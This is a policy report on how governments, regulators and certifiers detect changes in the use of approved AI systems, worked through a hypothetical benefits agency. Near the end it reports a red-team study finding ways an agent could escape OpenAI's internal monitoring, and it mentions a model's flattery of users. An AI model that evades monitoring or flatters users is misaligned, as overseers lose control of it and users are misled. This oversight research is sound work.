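The memo lists purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but each agency makes the final determination. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025) sets out seven minimum practices for these uses. For the benefits agency's fraud ranking, they might look like this:

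| Minimum practice | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the ranking on old claims whose outcome is known |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, the data and the likely effects on claimants |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check every month whether it flags some groups more often |
| Training | Teach investigators what a high rank does and does not mean |
| Human oversight | Name the people who can overrule the ranking or switch it off |
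| Remedies and appeals | Let claimants contest a decision that relied on the ranking |
| Feedback | Consult caseworkers and claimants |

Agencies had 365 days from April 3, 2025, to document these practices. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI for that purpose.

Agencies can be exempted from these practices in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them for a specific use, after finding in writing that following them would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The agency has to publish the waiver and report it to OMB, so outsiders can at least see that a check was skipped. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Agencies running a pilot should still follow the practices where practicable and, where possible, tell people about the pilot and let them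 choose whether to take part.

The American and Canadian rules differ most in how they treat pilots. If the benefits agency tried its fraud ranking on 500 real claimants, Canada would require a full assessment first. An American agency could start with only its chief AI officer's certification. A claimant wrongly suspected during the pilot would face the same delay as in a full deployment. But the American exemption lets agencies learn from a small trial before committing to a large one, and certification means someone outside the project knows about the trial.

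FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that several parts of the Justice Department had not finished their required assessments as the April 2026 deadline approached, though they said the work was in progress. This was not necessarily a breach, but existing uses could continue until then, so some of the most sensitive ones may have run for months before anyone completed an assessment. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a think tank, complained that the department's descriptions made it very hard to tell who was testing or overseeing its tools.

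### What the American inventories count

US agencies also have to list their AI uses every year. OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026, with 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them (1,818), and the rest were at other stages, such as development.

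Estimates of the growth in federal AI uses from 2024 to 2025 differ because sources use different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares the 2025 total with 1,757 uses in 2024 and reports a rise of 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) starts from roughly 2,133, which gives a rise of 69%.

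NASA alone accounts for a good part of either increase, with 425 reported uses, up from about 18 the year before. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, whether the overall rise came from better reporting or from more AI. "It's probably both and also NASA," she said. NASA's inventory grew more than twentyfold in a year, which makes it an unreliable measure of how much AI the agency was using before.

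The number of uses that agencies label high-impact is also hard to interpret, because it varies substantially between agencies, according to FedScoop. An agency with few high-impact entries may do little that affects the public, or it may read "principal basis" narrowly. The label triggers all seven practices, so an agency avoids considerable work each time it decides that a use is not high-impact.

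Agencies' AI inventories have had omissions and errors for years. GAO reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information about their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* still called for better inventories after the 2025 figures came out.

The 2025 rules also changed what an agency has to list. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf AI products individually. Instead, agencies certify on a form that they have such uses. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not have to file this form. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, now lists individual and consolidated uses separately.

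High-impact uses still need their own entry, even when staff use an ordinary commercial product. If the benefits agency ranked claims with a general-purpose chatbot, it would have to list the ranking separately from drafting and meeting notes. The agency could still omit the ranking, even though this division is reasonable in principle. It would already have ticked a box saying that it uses chatbots, and the person filling in the form might not know what the fraud team was doing with one.

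### Councils that approve surveillance

In several American cities, elected politicians decide whether to allow new uses. Oakland's surveillance ordinance, adopted in 2018, requires a public hearing and council approval before a department acquires a surveillance technology or uses an existing one for a purpose, in a manner or in a location that the council has not approved. The department must publish a report on the likely effects and a proposed use policy. A commission of residents examines both before the council votes. The department must then report each year on how it used the technology.

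The trigger for review is unusually clear because any purpose outside the approved policy needs a vote, so officials don't have to judge whether a change is "significant". Residents can also go to court to enforce the ordinance, whereas under procurement law a benefits claimant has no standing to challenge an order that affects them.

San Diego shows what can happen without such a rule. In December 2016 its council approved a project to install energy-saving streetlights, many of them with sensors to collect traffic and parking data. The sensors included cameras. In August 2018, police investigating a killing realised that a nearby streetlight might have recorded it. They obtained the footage, and police began to use streetlight video regularly as evidence in serious cases. Most residents, and some of the councillors who had voted for the project, learned of this only in 2019.

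The new use required no new contract or additional cameras. The council had already approved the equipment, and no rule required the police to return for approval of a different use. The footage helped solve serious crimes, which made the new use easy to defend case by case. But the council had never decided whether it wanted a network of police cameras, or who could search the recordings and for what purposes.

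The mayor had the cameras switched off in September 2020 after public protest, and the city adopted a surveillance ordinance in 2022. When the police then proposed a new network of 500 streetlight cameras, this time with automatic licence-plate readers, they had to publish a policy and defend it in public. The city's privacy advisory board recommended rejecting the plan, but the council approved it in August 2023.

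The ordinance changed who made the decision, although it did not stop the cameras and a reader who opposes them may think it failed. Councillors voted in 2023 after hearing the objections, whereas detectives had in effect decided for themselves in 2018. An ordinance like Oakland's would not have prevented that first use, since it lets police act in an emergency and report afterwards, but it would have required a vote before the practice became routine.

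This approach suits cameras better than office software. A city has a limited number of surveillance technologies, and cameras are visible from the street. A council could hardly hold a hearing each time a clerk used a chatbot for a new task, and these ordinances would probably not cover most of those tasks.

### A declared use with a weak review

Knowing how an AI system will be used doesn't guarantee a careful review. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a purchase with a clear intended use. The province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to conversations between doctors and patients and write the medical notes.

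During the evaluation, officials had noticed errors in the notes from most of the approved suppliers' systems, including incorrect, invented and missing information. Five of the 20 suppliers had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required. Eleven had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate. No one had comprehensively evaluated whether the suppliers had reduced the risk of bias.

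The evaluators asked a relevant question and got a worrying answer, but the suppliers still qualified. A form that names the use makes such problems easier to find, but someone also needs the authority and willingness to reject a supplier because of them.

Ontario's ordinary route for AI projects also has a gap after approval. A ministry fills in a workbook about its proposed system, one committee endorses the project and another approves it. The province's diagram then shows a stage for tracking the project, but the auditors found that nobody had set responsibilities, guidelines or timelines for it. A ministry that made a change to what its system did would have had no clear contact to report it to.

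### Uses nobody declares

The same audit has some of the best figures on AI that never reaches a reviewer. Ontario had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat. Between April and August 2025, unapproved sites made up 94% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites. Staff visited 400 AI websites in those months, and Microsoft's security software rated 244 of them unsafe.

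These figures count website visits, so they do not show how many of the uses mattered. Some uses were probably harmless, such as asking for help with a spreadsheet formula. But the ministry had not blocked the unsafe sites and had no controls to stop staff from accidentally uploading personal information to them. Only 1,800 of about 55,000 employees had taken the voluntary course on responsible use.

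Even the approved tool could be used in an unapproved way. Copilot Chat protected government data automatically when staff opened the tool in the default browser, but the protection was off if they used Chrome or Firefox without signing in to their work account. An employee could truthfully report using the approved assistant and might never learn that the data had gone out under different terms.

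The province did know which sites staff had visited, because its security software logged them, along with the number of users and the size of the files or questions they sent. An agency could use these logs to find undeclared tools without relying on anyone to fill in a form. Such records are much less useful for finding undeclared uses of an approved tool. At the benefits agency, a log might show that a clerk had sent the assistant 30 pages, but not whether they were a draft leaflet or a claimant's medical file.

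Reading the questions themselves would reveal more, but it would intrude on the privacy of staff and claimants. A reviewer could limit the intrusion by reading a small random sample, or by having software look only for certain signs, such as claim numbers. Neither method would catch everything, but a manager who found claim numbers in an assistant approved for drafting leaflets would know to ask staff how they were using it.

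General-purpose assistants are hard to cover with use reviews because a new use is no longer a project. A traditional fraud-detection system has a budget, a supplier and a launch date, and each gives somebody a chance to ask about an assessment. A clerk who pastes ten claims into a chatbot and asks which look suspicious has created a fraud-ranking system in about a minute. If the answers seem helpful, the clerk may do it again the next day and tell a colleague, without thinking of any of this as deploying a system.

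Canada's directive would cover this use as soon as the answers influenced a decision. M-25-21 would probably treat it as high-impact if the clerk relied on the answers. Both countries' rules handle this case fairly well, but the clerk would have to recognise that what looks like a chat window is an automated decision system.

### The cost of paperwork

The usual objection to reviewing every use is the paperwork. Staff won't answer 106 questions to get ten minutes of help with a briefing note. If the rules require it, they will either give up a useful tool or use it without telling anyone. Hidden use is worse than having no rule, because managers will believe the register is complete. Reviewers would also spend more time on meeting summaries and less on the fraud ranking. OMB accepted a version of this argument when it decided that listing every off-the-shelf use was impracticable.

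Supporters of use reviews reply that the effort spent on a review should depend on the stakes, as it already does under Canada's four impact levels and the American high-impact category. These tiers answer most of the objection that reviews take too much effort. They help less with undeclared uses, because somebody still has to put each use in the right tier. That person often wants to get on with the work, and may know little about how the output will be used later. For example, a caseworker might call a summary "background reading" even though the officer who receives it reads nothing else.

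An agency can make that first judgement easier by giving staff a rule they can apply without knowing the law. For example, the benefits agency could let clerks use the assistant freely for general text, but require them to ask before they enter a claimant's details or let its output influence what happens to a claim. Clerks could check in a few seconds whether they were about to do either, and only those who were would go on to the longer form. The rule would have caught the case summaries and the fraud ranking at the start, if the clerks remembered it and were willing to wait for an answer.

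## Change rules in product regulation and AI certification

To tell whether they are about to use an assistant in a new way, clerks need to know which use their agency approved. Product regulators require manufacturers to state what a product is for before they sell it, so that anyone can compare later changes with that description. The EU applies this method to AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to medical devices that contain AI. Certifiers instead assess how an organisation manages its AI, and the rules for the most capable models mostly concern how much a new version differs from an old one.

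### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually its developer, must check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. This check is called a conformity assessment.

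The classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification make providers responsible for stating this purpose clearly and unambiguously.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

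Schnurr tests the definition on an invented retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change to the hiring system | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, feeds in attendance data and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear: same kind of purpose, but more people affected |
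| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear: routine, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear: risk may change although no code has |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning ahead. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the European Commission's *Article 43* explicitly states that changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr points out that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to draw up the first assessment.

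Buyers have a similar choice when they write a contract, but they can get broad coverage just by adding the words "AI services". A provider that wants to cover future model swaps has to assess what they might do, which should take more work. How much more will depend in practice on the provider's own standards, because providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside body, so a new assessment after a substantial modification will usually mean that the provider checks its own work again.

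Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer can skip tests in the reassessment for anything the change did not affect. This makes compliance cheaper, but someone has to know which parts were unaffected.

Schnurr's hospital example shows why that can be difficult. One AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and others use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set how readily a ward alarm sounds. The supplier of the first system retrains it to be more accurate for elderly patients, under a plan it declared in advance. The other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them with, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Each supplier could correctly conclude that it had made no substantial modification.

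### When the user becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* comes closest among European rules to catching the benefits agency's fraud ranking. It treats an organisation as the legal provider of an AI system, with all of a provider's duties, if the organisation changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems and applies even without a new order, payment or line of code.

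Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. If the agency were in the EU, it would therefore probably become a provider when it began using its letter-writing assistant to rank claims. It would have to assess the system, document it and manage its risks, which most agencies have never done for software they bought.

The original supplier would stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes handing over enough technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The supplier has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a company that sold a tool for writing letters and never agreed to support fraud detection.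 But almost any supplier of a general assistant has a reason to put such an exclusion in its terms, and an agency that ignored it would take on a provider's duties with no right to the original supplier's information.

The rule gives the duty to the organisation that knows about the new use, but it still depends on that organisation noticing. Schnurr describes a company that gives every employee a chatbot. Personnel staff rank applicants by hand, but some use the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The benefits agency's case summaries raise a similar question.

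Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of focusing on serious risks. Companies that sell general-purpose tools would welcome a high threshold, and Microsoft was among the firms that gave support or input to the series that published the paper. Schnurr's concern is still reasonable, because a small firm that summarises 30 CVs could hardly produce the paperwork expected of a software company.

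The rule is hard to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent connected to an organisation's systems might start sorting applicants as part of a larger job, even though no one chose that purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk classification to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help settle whether the system is high-risk, but it would leave open Schnurr's question about who is responsible for it.

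### The dates, and systems sold before them

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as hiring or benefits | December 2, 2027 |
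| Safety parts of regulated products, or such products themselves | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems applies by type and model. If a supplier has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling more without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This resembles a framework authorisation granted without any review. The exemption exists because a manufacturer might otherwise have to redesign a product halfway through a production run.

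The exemption for public bodies ends in 2030, but until then it gives them a reason to start using AI systems early. A benefits agency that began ranking claims in November 2027 would seem to have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changed significantly. An agency that began in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Because the test for losing the exemption refers to the system's design, extending the ranking from housing claims to disability claims probably would not end it.

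### Agreeing on changes before they happen

Medical regulators have dealt with changing software for longer. A US manufacturer that significantly alters an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019 so that planned updates would not need a new application, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

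The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the plan should contain. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The manufacturer describes each planned change. It might want to retrain a model on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It writes down how it will develop, test and introduce the change. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* stresses that this protocol must include acceptance criteria, fixed in advance.
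3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. The manufacturer later makes the change, runs the agreed tests and releases the new version if it passes. It does not have to apply again.

Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require the manufacturer to make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially alters what the device is for. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help companies decide whether a change needs a new submission.

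The benefits agency could write a similar plan with its supplier. The plan might let the supplier replace the model if the new one drafted 200 test letters with no more wrong deadlines than the original and disagreed with the clerk in a set of cases where the clerk was mistaken. Summarising case files and ranking claims would fall outside the plan and need a new review. This would suit both sides better than a notice after the change, because the supplier would know in advance what it had to prove and the agency would get a test of the letters as well as the servers.

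Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs) without surgery, has already been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The developers used each patient's data in only one part of the training and testing, so that the model could not score well by recognising a patient it had already seen. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

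Keeping the original targets prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and the rule lets each version be up to two percentage points worse than the last. Five updates could bring detection down to 80%, even though each one passed. With a fixed floor of 88%, the second of these updates would fail. Fibresolve's overall targets were fixed, but its checks on groups of patients compared each update with the previous version, so in principle a group's results could still get slightly worse each time.

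### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries of all 168 such devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology.

That was before the August 2025 guidance, so the share may have risen since. But *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in May that a newer study in JAMA Health Forum still found that most manufacturers were not using PCCPs. The study's researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. By then the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to a congressional brief quoted by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

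Almarie and colleagues suspect that companies are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. Some may not intend to update their models and so have little use for a plan. A plan also requires a company to know now which improvements it will want in two years, and a maker of scan-reading software can probably predict that better than the supplier of a general chatbot. The difficulty of predicting improvements is the main obstacle to using the method for office assistants. A plan could easily list "newer models", but its tests would be useful only for tasks somebody had thought of.

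The public also learns little about how well the devices work. Only 49 of the 168 summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity, and 26 reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. An outsider would usually have no baseline for checking whether an update had made a device worse for Black patients.

### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach the American market by a much older route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. It may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

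Of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied, 159 came through this route. The typical review took 151 days, compared with 372 for devices of a new type. The predicates had a median age of 2.2 years, but 50 of the 141 different predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. A company can therefore get clearance for a machine-learning product partly by comparing it with conventional software.

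Each new device is compared with its predicate, which was usually cleared by comparison with an even older device, so small differences can add up over successive clearances. If each step took 2.2 years, a device cleared today would be four or five comparisons away from one on sale ten years ago, and nobody would be required to compare those two directly.

The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip, which the company recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its lineage through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied recalled devices more broadly in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times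 as likely to undergo one themselves as devices with other predicates.

The hip is a single case, chosen because it failed. The recall figures cover many more devices, but part of the difference could arise because risky products, such as heart pumps, tend to have other risky products as predicates. Neither study was about AI. Almarie and colleagues measured the age and type of AI devices' predicates but did not look at harm, so it is not known whether chains of comparison have made medical AI less safe.

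When Congress authorized change control plans in 2022, it seems to have seen the danger that a company could get a new product cleared by comparing it with an update the FDA had never separately reviewed. The law lets a competitor compare its device only with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with versions the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

Requiring a device to be similar to an earlier one also does not control how people describe or use it after clearance. An earlier review, cited by Almarie and colleagues, found that nearly one-fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised as having capabilities missing from their cleared uses. Doctors are also generally free to use a device for purposes the FDA did not clear. The FDA's written purpose gives an investigator something to check an advertisement against, which is more than most of the McKinsey call-ups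 offered, but it does not by itself stop claims and uses from going beyond the clearance.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A supplier may offer a buyer a different kind of assurance, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and study how its AI systems may affect people. An accredited certification firm audits the organisation against these requirements.

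The certificate's scope statement names the activities, and often the sites, that the audit covered. A company might certify "the development and support of the claims assistant at the Lyon office" and leave out its other products. A buyer should read the scope statement first, since a certificate for one division doesn't cover a product made in another.

Even within a certificate's scope, auditors examine the organisation's procedures and do not approve each AI system. The general rules for certification firms forbid clients to put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product has passed. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate, and it has since released many models without needing a new one for each, because the certificate concerns how the company manages AI.

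Certification lasts for three years. In each calendar year between full audits, the auditing firm must carry out at least one surveillance audit. The auditors look at complaints, the organisation's internal audits, progress on earlier problems and any changes. The organisation must also report major changes to its management system or its scope without waiting for the next audit.

The standard does require organisations to re-review individual systems by repeating the impact assessment at planned intervals and when they propose a significant change. If the benefits agency held a certificate, its own procedure ought to catch the fraud ranking, and the auditor would check a sample of AI uses to see whether the procedure works. If the auditor picked eight of the agency's 60 listed uses at random, any particular use would have about a 13% chance of being checked. An unlisted use would come up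 only by luck, perhaps because a clerk mentioned it in an interview.

Sampling files is a sensible way to check a large organisation, and an auditor who finds two bad files out of eight will ask about the rest. A certificate held by the supplier is much less helpful for the same problem. It may show that the supplier tests new models carefully, but it doesn't cover the agency's clerks. Buyers also rarely see the audit report, so they may know only that the supplier passed an audit on a certain date.

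### New versions of the most capable models

Regulators of general-purpose models must decide when a new version counts as a new model. In the EU, this question first arises when one company modifies another's model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, the modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Commission's rough guide is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power it took to train the original, a threshold discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

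A threshold of this kind is easy to apply, and it exempts the thousands of firms that adapt models with little computing power. It also misses changes that need almost none. Rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions requires no training, yet a single added line may have been enough to cause Grok's antisemitic posts. The benefits agency would never come near the threshold, whatever it did with its assistant, so its duties would come from the separate rule on changes of purpose.

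The original developers have their own arrangement, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter expects a full assessment of systemic risks before a company releases one of the most capable models. The company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To claim this for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, it must broadly show that:

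- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- it knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. This saves experts' time for models that are more capable, which seems right when developers release several versions a year. The comparison resembles 510(k) clearance, but it is done separately for each risk and tests the new model's capabilities directly. Its weakness is that it relies on quick benchmarks, which can miss changes like GPT-4o's flattery.

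Under the code, companies should also update their reports to the EU's AI Office when something undermines their earlier reasoning. More training after release, new tools, or a material change in how people use the model can do this. Including changes in use is unusual in rules for developers, who are normally responsible for the model but not for what customers do with it. But the company has to look for effects on systemic risks, and a benefits agency's fraud ranking would be far too small to require an update.

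California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. It requires companies to publish a report when they release a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

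The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead publish a safety framework that explains how they decide. Two companies could therefore treat the same update differently and both obey the law. Suppliers also apply FedRAMP's categories themselves, but the published framework has the advantage that anyone can read the company's criterion and ask why a particular release did not meet it. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to follow their criteria but also some reason to write them vaguely.

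### Assessors with a desk in the building

Each of these schemes produces a document that describes a system on a certain date, and most rely on the developer to say when the document is out of date. In late 2026, two developers announced a different arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of Anthropic's own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

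OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors who stay at a company should be able to notice things that a review on a set date misses. They could see a change to a model's instructions that the company regarded as routine, hear staff argue about whether a release counts as substantial, or learn that a safeguard described in spring was switched off in summer. They would not have to wait for the company to notify them. Because they have the right to publish, their doubts also need not stay private, as assessors' doubts reportedly did in the GCC High case.

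There is some evidence that deep access helps reviewers find problems. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes several ways an agent could escape monitoring. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, were not monitored at all when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

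METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, also from October, supports the same conclusion. METR staff saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought Anthropic was most likely right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities.

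Both reviews described the position as it stood in July 2026 but were not published until October. They show what outsiders can learn from internal access, but they cannot show whether the same people would notice a change in week 30 of a permanent posting. The arrangement at Anthropic is seven weeks old and OpenAI's is about three, and neither has yet produced a public example of a change that a fixed-date assessment had missed. Long postings also carry a risk, since assessors who spend every day with the staff may come to see things as the staff do.

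The agreed scope of an assessment will matter as much as the assessor's access. An assessor inside OpenAI could discover before any customer that a new model flatters its users, if the scope included checking for that. But the assessor would have no particular reason to know that clerks at a benefits agency had begun using the model to rank claims, and customer confidentiality would make it hard to find out.

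Under a third arrangement, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. If the auditors concentrate on those controls, their work may look more like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than like METR's posting at Anthropic. Much will then depend on whether they return when a model changes or only for the next annual visit.

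## Comparing review designs on the same set of changes

A yearly audit is one of many review designs that can reveal changes to an approved AI system. Their records are hard to compare because each design has dealt with different products and risks. A fairer method is to apply them all to the same five changes at the invented benefits agency: the supplier swapped in a new model, staff began using the assistant to summarise case files and then to rank claims for fraud checks, a housing department joined the contract, and the assistant gained the ability to change records.

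Suppose the agency relies on one design at a time, the supplier gives every notice it owes, and the licence costs a flat fee per user, so new uses cost nothing extra. In the table, "before" means a reviewer hears of the change before it takes effect. "If declared" means the reviewer hears beforehand only if staff report their plans. "Blocked" means the software prevents the change until somebody alters a setting.

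| Design | New model | Case summaries | Fraud ranking | Housing department joins | Power to change records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | No | No | No | Before | No |
| Advance notice from the supplier, no veto | Before | No | No | No | Before |
| Notice from the supplier afterwards | After | No | No | No | After |
| Cap on cumulative value | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
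| Expiry date | At expiry | At expiry | At expiry | At expiry | At expiry |
| Pre-agreed range of changes | Before | If declared | If declared | If declared | Before |
| Trigger based on use | No | If declared | If declared | If declared | Perhaps |
| Random audit of orders | No | No | No | After, if drawn | No |
| Technical limits on data and permissions | No | Blocked | Perhaps | No | Blocked |

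These verdicts come from reasoning about the example, since nobody seems to have tested the nine designs against each other.

### Changes that involve no order

Approving every order sounds like the strictest design, yet it catches only the housing department, because the other four changes involve no order. A random audit of orders and a cap on spending have the same gap. An agency that adopted all three could check the housing department three times and never look at the fraud ranking. (A cap does suit the Canadian chains of contracts, where the total grew large while most single orders looked ordinary.)

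Approval is inconsistent even when the law requires it. The chief information officer of the US Department of Veterans Affairs must approve its IT contracts, but GAO's *IT Management* (2023) reports that the department had no evidence of this approval for 4,513 of 11,644 new IT contract actions (39%). GAO examined 26 of these actions more closely and found no documented approval for 14. Offices that do not specialise in IT had managed 13 of those 14. Officials said their contracting software did not remind staff of the requirement.

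The department was not unusual. In an earlier study of ten agencies, GAO found that only 11 of 96 randomly chosen IT contracts had received the required review and approval. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, adds that in 26 other cases officials had approved preliminary papers instead of the final contract. A reviewer of AI uses who sees only a preliminary paper could approve "a drafting tool" and never learn what the agency finally bought.

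### An expiry date in San Diego

An expiry date is the only design that reaches all five changes, because it does not depend on anyone noticing them. It is also slow. If the agency's approval lasts three years and clerks start ranking claims in the eighth month, they can do so for more than two years before anyone has to review the change. The reviewer might then renew the approval without asking how staff use the assistant.

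Research on function creep offers a case for scheduled reviews. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features, whereas most writers treat it as a departure from normal operation. If the essay is right, it makes little sense to wait for somebody to report an exception before reviewing a system.

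San Diego has tried something close to an expiry date. Its surveillance ordinance requires a yearly review at which the council can renegotiate, cancel or alter its authorisation of a technology, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The council approved streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers in 2023 and then voted several times to keep them. On November 16, 2026, it voted 7–0 at the yearly review to end the use of the readers.

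The council had voted to continue only five months earlier. According to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS article republished by the local campaign group PANA, one councillor had withdrawn his support in October over fears about immigration enforcement. News reports then alleged that police had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The council president moved the review up from December. The yearly vote gave councillors an easy way to act, but the outcome seems to have changed because of news reports rather than the review.

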